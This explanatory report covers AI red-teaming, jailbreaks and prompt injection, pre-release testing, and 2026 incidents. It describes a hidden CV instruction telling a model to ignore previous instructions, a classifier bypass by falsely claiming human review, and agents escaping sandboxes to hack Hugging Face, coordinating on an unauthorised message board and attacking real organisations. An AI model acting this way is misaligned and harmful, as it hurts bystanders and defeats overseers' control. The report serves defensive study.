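# AI security testing before release, and the weaknesses found only afterwards

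## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the stages at which they are tested

AI developers test their models for security weaknesses before release. Their staff and invited outsiders deliberately attack a model to find where it fails, a practice known as red-teaming. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the US military used the term in the 1960s for teams that played the part of the Soviet Union. Much of the attention goes to two weaknesses of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards exist to prevent. Safeguards here means everything a developer puts in place against misuse, from the model's training to the monitoring of accounts. Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions.

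Large-scale testing has not stopped outsiders from finding such weaknesses soon after a release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the preceding weeks, its own teams, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several private organisations had attacked the model's safeguards for "thousands of hours in total", according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for weaknesses they report under set rules), counted eleven jailbreaks from its existing catalogue that worked on the model within hours of release. Three days after the launch, the US government restricted access to the model over another reported bypass. Outsiders found these weaknesses so quickly partly because of the kind of jailbreak involved, and partly because of who could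 test what, and when.

### How the two attacks differ

In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something it was set to refuse. For example, a developer might set a homework assistant to refuse to write finished essays. A pupil then asks it to play a character in a story, a proud student who reads a complete essay aloud to the class, and the assistant writes the essay. The model has two conflicting aims, to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and Business Standard describes jailbreaks as exploiting the gap between them.

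*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example of prompt injection. A recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs against the requirements of a job. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This form of injection is indirect because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later read, such as a CV, a web page or an email.

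People often use "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" interchangeably. Willison (2024), who coined the term "prompt injection", objected to this on his blog. Under his definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application combines trusted instructions from its developer with text from an untrusted source. Blue41, a group at the Belgian university KU Leuven, instead treats jailbreaking as an attacker's goal and prompt injection as a method that can serve that goal or others, such as leaking confidential data. Under either definition, a single attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

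The distinction between jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection matters in practice mainly because the victims differ. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot is its user, and the victims are usually other people, such as the owners of a computer network if the model helps to write malware. With indirect prompt injection, the user is often the victim, along with the organisation whose files and accounts the system can reach. The remedies differ as well. Jailbreaks are mostly for the model's developer to fix. Developers can also train a model to resist injected instructions, but the company that builds a product on the model decides which tools and data it can use. David C emphasises those decisions and recommends ordinary, non-AI limits on what the system can do. He also passes on the rule that a model reading a stranger's email should have no more privileges than the stranger would.

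### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get the model to answer requests that were probably harmless, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak has to find another for the next step of the plan, whereas a universal one can be reused.

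In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as universal if its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under a stated scoring rule. A jailbreak that works for explosives but fails for hacking can therefore still count as universal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a graded scale in its draft rating framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), a jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for one action or target, and three if it works across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack.

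These definitions differ, so a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak should include the definition they used and how they searched. Timm and colleagues found none in Fable 5 after 1,500 attacks, but they chose every attack in advance and left out methods that adapt to the model's replies. Whether something counts as a jailbreak also depends on the developer's intentions. Anthropic does not count tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model, as jailbreaks, because it publishes those instructions.

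### The layers of safeguards

Anthropic names four layers for Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring. Other developers use similar combinations.

In safety training, or refusal training, developers train the model itself to decline dangerous requests and resist known kinds of attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, rates this kind of training as effective against attempts at misuse, though not robustly so.

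A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. A prompt that gets the model to comply must still get past the classifier. Anthropic tested one such system on 10,000 jailbreak prompts and reported, according to Business Standard, that the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Classifiers need extra computing power, and they sometimes block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" annoyed users but made it less likely that a classifier error would let something dangerous through.

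Access rules determine who can use which version of a model. Anthropic also released the model underlying Fable 5 as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, but only to a few partners who work on defensive cybersecurity.

Most monitoring happens after the conversation, when the company searches stored exchanges for patterns of misuse and can close the accounts responsible. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days for this purpose. Monitoring can stop an attack that needs many answers before it is complete, though the attacker keeps the answers already given.

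The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its second update, compares layered safeguards, which developers call defence in depth, to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. This works only if the layers have different weaknesses, and a well-disguised request may fool both the model and the classifier.

### Why a patch is less certain than in ordinary software

Programmers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing the faulty code. For example, SQL injection is an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and developers can prevent it by writing queries so that the database never treats the user's text as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent fix, because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data. AI models in general are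 shaped by data rather than a programmer's logic, so they have no faulty line of code to correct. For that reason, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers their vulnerabilities harder to pin down than software bugs, even when they are easy to exploit.

Developers can retrain a model or a classifier on examples of an attack and then measure how often the attack still succeeds. In over 99% of cases, Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 blocks the technique that prompted the government's order, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did. The 99% figure covers only that technique. Timm and colleagues expected developers to have patched the widely shared wordings of public jailbreaks, so they rewrote the ones they collected. The mechanism behind a jailbreak carries over to a new wording, and their 67 building blocks yield more than 100 million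 valid combinations. Testing is also harder because a model can answer the same prompt differently on another try.

How much this slows repairs is disputed. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by saying that fixes require long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The Fable 5 case supports their view for known techniques, because Anthropic had its new classifier ready in under three weeks. It does not show how long a model stays safe against techniques not yet reported.

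### The stages of a model's life

During training, only the developer's staff can test a model. They have full access to its weights (the numbers that make up the model), its training data and its unfinished versions.

The next stage is internal use, when employees run the model for evaluations and for their own work. A capable model can do damage before the public can use it, so developers test it in a controlled environment, cut off from real users, data and outside systems, where staff record its actions and can stop them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes such precautions at OpenAI, which could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had critical hacking abilities. OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

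Before release, developers also invite outsiders. These include UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as well as nonprofits such as METR and Apollo Research. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort the access they get into levels:

- Black-box access lets testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
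- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including the ability to train it further.

Even black-box testers may receive a version of the model without refusals or classifiers. They need it to find out what the model could do for an attacker if every safeguard failed, and the version with safeguards to test whether those safeguards hold.

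Testers have little time at this stage. Charnock and colleagues found access periods from less than a week to more than 20 business days; Apollo and UK AISI had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access is still at the developer's discretion, is often only black-box, and has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch. Short sessions also affect where testers look. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, paid crowdworkers kept returning to areas where harmful answers came easily and left harder ones alone.

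All of this is pre-release testing, which many sources call pre-deployment testing. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, also limits this testing because it may change the model's behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use, and Fattahi (2026), in a commentary with the same title, notes that this undermines the tests.

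Some models then get a limited release to selected customers, as Mythos 5 did. From this stage on, the model is a live system, meaning that customers or the public are already using it. The selected customers use it for real work, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

Once a model is publicly released, anyone can attack it, though normally only through black-box access and with all the safeguards on. Researchers who first get access at this stage are in some respects worse placed than invited testers. Charnock and colleagues point out that the safeguards hide what the model is capable of, and that limits on the number of requests can keep results from reaching statistical significance. Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them and get white-box access.

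Finally, other companies build the model into products such as email assistants and recruiting tools, which connect it to documents, accounts and software that the model's own testers never had access to. These companies can test the whole product and usually control the surrounding code, but they cannot see inside the model. Much of the risk from indirect prompt injection arises at this stage, because the harm depends on what the product allows the model to read and do.

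### Who finds weaknesses after release

Reports that "the public" has broken a model can refer to three quite different groups.

Ordinary users are by far the largest group. Anthropic spoke of hundreds of millions of people in connection with Fable 5. Ordinary users mostly come across a weakness by accident or out of curiosity, and few would know how to reproduce it. If they report it at all, they are likely to use a button in the product, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google's button offers no way to describe the method behind a bad answer.

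Skilled hobbyists attack models for fun, reputation or prize money. They share methods on social media, forums and chat servers, and some publish what they find immediately. The security company Gray Swan (2026) counts more than 23,000 red-teamers in the community around its jailbreak and prompt-injection contests. Claims from outside the laboratories can be hard to judge at first. For example, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 in the week of its launch.

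Professional outside researchers work at universities, nonprofits, security firms and sometimes other AI companies. Amazon's researchers, for example, found the bypass that led to the government's order on Fable 5. Professionals tend to test systematically and to state how they decide whether an attack succeeded. Many practise coordinated disclosure, in which they report privately to the developer and publish only after a fix or an agreed delay (an embargo). They also have more to lose if a developer sues or bans them. Looking for harmful answers breaches developers' usage policies, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that safe harbour, a promise not to take such action against researchers who test in good faith, may not clearly cover jailbreaks.

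Testers can belong to more than one group or move between them. FAR.AI tests models for developers before release and also publishes its own results on released models, and a contest winner may later do paid work for a laboratory. Criminals search for the same weaknesses and have good reason to keep them secret, so any count of known jailbreaks omits an unknown number that criminals have found.

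## The case for testing in a controlled environment before release

Any weakness that a model still has at release is available to whoever finds it first, criminals included. Testing the model beforehand in a controlled environment gives the developer a head start. The argument for doing so has five premises:

- A test that goes wrong harms no bystander.
- Testers can stop the test, record it and repeat it.
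- They can use versions of the model without safeguards.
- The developer can fix what they find before attackers have access.
- Nobody can undo some releases, above all the publication of a model's weights.

### How well the premises hold

The risk to bystanders during testing depends on what the model can do. If testers jailbreak a chatbot, it produces a dangerous answer in a log that only they read. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by running commands and using tools, can also act on other computers, so bystanders are safe only if the test environment is actually sealed. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* compares ordinary product testing to employees driving souped-up trucks inside a closed arena. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted there, thinks AI testing is more like a test flight in which the plane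 falls on people who were never passengers.

The ability to stop a test helps only if somebody is watching. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 recorded runs of its hacking tests, looking for any in which Claude had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had found three incidents by the second day, the earliest from April. The recordings let Anthropic find the incidents later, but nobody had read them closely enough at the time to stop the runs.

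In a controlled environment, testers can repeat a test with one layer of protection changed and the rest left alone, which outsiders studying a live system can rarely do. After one of its own tests went wrong, OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model attacks computer infrastructure while working on the same kind of task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate can drop more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

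Testers in a controlled environment can be given unprotected versions of a closed model, which outsiders almost never have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the two government institutes a range of models, from unprotected to fully protected. Their testers first developed attacks on the unprotected model and then refined them against increasingly strong defences. They could also see the scores that the safety classifiers gave each attempt, which showed how close a failed attack had come to working, whereas a member of the public sees only that the request failed. The drawback is that an unprotected model is also the most dangerous kind to lose control of.

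The same collaboration partly supports the premise about early fixes. Testers got past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched the flaw. They also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. However, early testing protects the public only from weaknesses found in time, and Anthropic writes that the institutes found vulnerabilities both before and after deployment, without saying how many they found at each stage.

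Finding weaknesses before release matters most when the developer cannot take the model back. A company that hosts its own model can add a classifier later or withdraw the model, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026. Once a model's weights are published, people can run their own copies without the developer's classifiers and monitoring, and can train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that even a power to restrict a model in Europe might not matter if the model remained available on the internet. For open-weight models, test results can therefore change what attackers get only if they arrive before publication. The case for testing before release is much weaker for hosted models, where early testing mainly shortens the time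 during which an attacker could use a flaw.

### What a controlled environment needs

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives some of the most detailed public guidance, written for outside organisations that test the company's unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. By default, these tests should run in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without internet access. The only outside connection should be to the model, and its access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should check the configuration before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to break out beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends letting these attempts run at length because an evaluation can involve thousands of runs, which gives even a rare kind of escape many chances to occur.

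Testers should invent the data and accounts they use, and check that none of it matches anything real. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the fictional company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website's domain. The internet connection was open by mistake, and in four runs Claude attacked the real company. A prompt injection test could use a mailbox of made-up messages and a payment account with no money in it.

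The system under test should have only the permissions its task requires. For example, to test whether a hidden instruction can make an email assistant leak a file, testers must let it send messages, but they can route those messages to a dummy server. Anthropic also asks testers to state the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase the limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, but the statement "You do not have internet access" is false. Claude had received a statement of the second kind before the three incidents, and it mistook the real systems it found for part of the simulation.

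Logs should cover the model's written reasoning, actions and network traffic, and a monitor should read them during the test. If the model goes outside the agreed scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic's monitor blocks suspicious actions before the computer carries them out. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

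Finally, testers need written authorisation. In conventional security testing, the system's owner states in writing what the testers may attack, when and by what methods, and they may not do anything else. Anthropic comes close to this by asking its partners to commit to its practices. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026 shows why the limits should be explicit. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute deliberately gave AI agents internet access for a hacking test, but nobody told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. UK AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

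AI security has no common standard for testing models before release. The essay *Red-teaming* points out that two exercises on the same model can differ completely in scope, access and timing. A developer's statement that it tested a model in a controlled environment therefore means little unless the developer also describes the controls.

### When containment fails

The best-documented failure took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it ran them with reduced safeguards. The main model was a research model that it never intended to release, and another was GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents based on these models escaped the test environment through previously unknown software flaws. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company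 that hosts AI models and datasets, because they expected to find solutions to the test there.

METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI concluded that agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible and instead tried increasingly risky methods. This is one reason Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm in advance that each challenge has a solution.

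Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Some of them copied private test material into a public dataset. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace its credentials, but it found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) also reported that its models had used four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI's customers were not affected.

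OpenAI was slow to notice the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face detected it independently and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face breach a day later. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but had not switched it on for these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this may be generous because OpenAI tuned its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour during the investigation.

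OpenAI then isolated the research model and moved risky work into more strongly separated environments. It made it compulsory to monitor written reasoning whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. It also paused part of the training of its newest models, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. Outsiders have examined only part of the incident. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and the last days before OpenAI noticed.

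In Anthropic's three incidents, Claude did not need to escape the test environment, because a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran it, had left the internet connection open. Claude got into three organisations with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. In the most serious case it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. Careful checks and live monitoring could have prevented these incidents. An unknown software flaw is harder to guard against, so test environments need layers of protection just as released models do.

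These failures show that tests can harm bystanders, and in one respect the tests were more dangerous than the released products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did. But all of the incidents came from tests of hacking ability, which gave computers to agents with reduced safeguards. Most jailbreak tests need only a written answer, and some tests of agents can also be run without real computers. In one set of experiments, Anthropic had a second language model make up the results of every command, so a deliberately misaligned model could attack only imaginary systems. This makes the test less realistic and may make the model more likely to recognize that it is being tested.

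For tests that do need real computers, containment has to keep pace with the model's abilities. Developers had some warning of those abilities. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that expert assessments and hacking benchmarks had already indicated that leading models could carry out such an attack.

### The European inquiries

The incidents also led to the first test of how far the EU's AI Act applies inside a developer's laboratory. In October 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most powerful models, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported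 that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Two days after the Bloomberg report, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the Commission itself had said only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

The companies may be able to rely on the Act's exemption for "any research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they go on the market, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the dispute is about a test that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment but did not. Lawyers cited by Constantin say the exemption puts testing outside the law. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that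 the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission has also told MLex that internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

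The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could instead be treated as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Under either reading, these tests were not kept away from the public, which makes an exemption for testing harder to justify.

### Models that are dangerous before release

METR made a more basic objection in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, well before these incidents. METR accepts that testing just before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can pursue goals that nobody intended. A test just before launch comes too late to address these risks. The risk of theft, in particular, makes training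 hard to reverse, because even if a company stops using a model, someone can steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them.

Later events have mostly supported METR. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule requiring tests before public release would not have covered it. Transformer describes a second unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private but got onto the internet and published them. OpenAI withdrew it from internal use until it had better safeguards. There is also some evidence of unauthorised access, but none of stolen weights. VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group of outsiders got into Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview through a supplier on the day it was announced.

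The case for controlled testing before release still holds, even though a model can't be assumed harmless until its launch. METR calls such testing probably necessary, though not sufficient, and asks developers to start earlier. It asks them, at a minimum, to test for dangerous abilities before employees use a model widely, and to try to forecast those abilities before training it. Earlier tests also need strong containment, since the run that reached Hugging Face was itself an early test of an internal model. More tests alone would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI already had evidence from training in May and did not act on it in time. Testing also does little against theft, for which METR recommends better protection of the weights.

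US state laws do little to fill this gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but sets no minimum standard for how well they do it. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted by Transformer, thinks the Hugging Face incident would not have been reportable under the state laws.

### What delay costs defenders

While a new model is being tested, people who would use it for protection have to do without it. A model that finds software flaws is useful to attackers, but also to software owners who want to repair those flaws first. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company's head, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement published by OpenAI. EU institutions also pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, as the IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes.

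People sometimes cite Hugging Face's experience in this argument. The company said it could not use American models to analyse the attack because it would have had to feed them large volumes of real attack commands, TechCentral.ie reported. It used open models on its own machines instead. Faster releases would not have helped, because the obstacle was the restrictions on models already on the market. The example still shows that open-weight models are useful for defence, which developers should weigh against the fact that publishing them cannot be undone.

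Holding back a model also makes it harder to check its developer's claims. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, made this point about Anthropic's decision not to release a model publicly. In remarks reproduced in the institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she said that withholding even a limited release for independent evaluation stops experts from validating what the company says.

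Testing itself usually causes only a short delay, since outside testers have tended to get days or weeks with a model. Long waits come from restricting a model after the results are in. Developers can reduce the effect of a wait by giving selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos. This helps only the defenders they select, and they may not know who will need it. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme for defenders only after the attack.

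## What invited testers find before release

Developers have invited outsiders to attack their language models for only a few years. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published one of the first large studies of such attacks. They paid 324 crowdworkers to try to get harmful answers from models of several sizes, and collected 38,961 attacks. Models trained with human feedback were harder to attack at larger sizes, while the other types were about equally easy to attack at every size.

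OpenAI had more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk test GPT-4, according to the system card, the safety report it published with the model in March 2023. Unlike most crowdworkers, these experts could judge whether a dangerous answer was correct. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources on its own, but it never had the version that OpenAI released, a problem testers still face.

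### One campaign, step by step

The tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched in July 2026 as its flagship model, show how pre-release testing works today. Most of the details come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The developer first chooses which harms to test for. OpenAI concentrated on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. For hacking, it set out three scenarios: a break-in at an industrial control system, a self-spreading attack on widely used software, and an intrusion into international banks that costs billions. Serious hacking takes an AI agent dozens to hundreds of steps, which makes narrow jailbreaks impractical, so the outside testers concentrated on universal ones.

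OpenAI brought in four private red-teaming organisations that it had worked with on earlier launches, and UK AISI ran its own tests. Returning testers save time because they already know the company's policies and safeguards and have built up a stock of techniques, but they may also search in the same places each time.

OpenAI gave the private organisations access on 3 June, about five weeks before it published the system card. They used a special connection that behaved like the finished product but also showed how the safety classifiers had labelled each message. They could also read the written reasoning of the safety monitor, a second AI model that decides whether to block an answer. UK AISI also received the exact wording of the policy.

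Testers attack models both by hand and with programs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how UK AISI's red team tested an unnamed chatbot. When the chatbot refused a dangerous request, the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually complied. OpenAI also ran automated searches for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 Sol, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip.

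To score a jailbreak, testers first check whether it produces forbidden output on several sample requests, using grading rules written for cybersecurity or biology. Jailbreaks that pass go on to longer tests such as CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks, because some jailbreaks get a model to comply but leave it less capable. The best one from OpenAI's automated search caused almost no loss of capability. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time. UK AISI applies a similar standard. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team, reserves the term "universal" for jailbreaks that help a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, which excludes those that only produce a single toxic reply.

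The developer then changes the safeguards, and the testers try again. After OpenAI's changes, the attack its automated search had found no longer worked at all. The company reports that it dealt with every finding from the four private organisations before launch. UK AISI, however, found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. Some let an agent carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, and the model appeared to keep its full skill. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported, but the institute expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

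OpenAI released the model anyway. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and the company judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI considers it likely that every model has some universal jailbreaks, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to discover. It also relies on other measures, such as suspending accounts, to stop an attacker who gets through once. A developer's announcement that a model has completed red-teaming therefore means that the developer finds the remaining risk acceptable, though testers may well have broken the model in every round.

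### The tests of ChatGPT Agent

A year earlier, the British and American governments had tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes both efforts. UK AISI attacked the safeguards against biological misuse, and CAISI attacked the product's security.

UK AISI began testing OpenAI's systems in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, meeting OpenAI's team roughly weekly. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI retrained parts of its classifiers, changed how it enforced its policies and fixed engineering problems in the product. Some of the flaws were mostly in the product's configuration, not the AI model, and let harmful inputs or outputs bypass moderation. Testers could find these only by attacking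 the whole product.

Private specialists worked alongside the institute. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan*, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and 16 of those attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. VentureBeat also reports that red teams found seven universal exploits. OpenAI says its testing of the biological safeguards totaled more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns.

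By the end of the summer, UK AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but developing them took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms. It could continue only because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that OpenAI would probably detect and ban a real attacker who tried the same thing.

CAISI found two previously unknown software flaws in ChatGPT Agent. At first its team thought the product's other defences would stop attackers from using them. The team then combined the flaws with an indirect prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and posed as the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

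CAISI attacked the product after OpenAI had released it, so this was not a success of testing before release. CAISI's early access had only helped its team learn how the system was built, and for a time the public used a product with this flaw. The attack required knowledge of both ordinary software security and language models, which is why jailbreak specialists alone are not enough.

Both institutes also tested Anthropic's classifiers, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, they found flaws that led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards, as well as attacks that disguised requests with ciphers and attacks that a program had refined automatically.

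### How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak

UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the time it takes to find one is more informative than whether it succeeds. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. For the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find a publicly known weakness and use it to get answers about biological misuse. The later system took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The institute thinks a novice would need far longer.

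This is good evidence that developers can make an attacker's work harder. It is weaker evidence of a general trend, because it comes from two systems and concerns biology, one of the areas developers defend most heavily. In this comparison, the institute also measured only whether the system complied, not whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could have used them.

The results for hacking are less encouraging. In 2026 UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agent tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went through what OpenAI describes as its most intensive safeguard testing so far, but the institute still often needed only hours to jailbreak it. The institute's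 access and methods changed between tests, so the times aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a fortyfold improvement.

One likely reason is that hacking has many more legitimate uses than making pathogens. UK AISI points out that a developer can block a subject more strictly when few people have a good reason to ask about it. A company that blocked every question about software flaws would lose users whose job is to repair them. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitoring system for GPT-5.6 flagged 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the hacking cases.

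More capable models are not reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and found that the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort a company puts into them.

### What special access adds

Testers with different access have reached opposite results on the same model. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of its testing, while FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on the model after its release and found none. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the cost of finding one by FAR.AI's method above $14,200.

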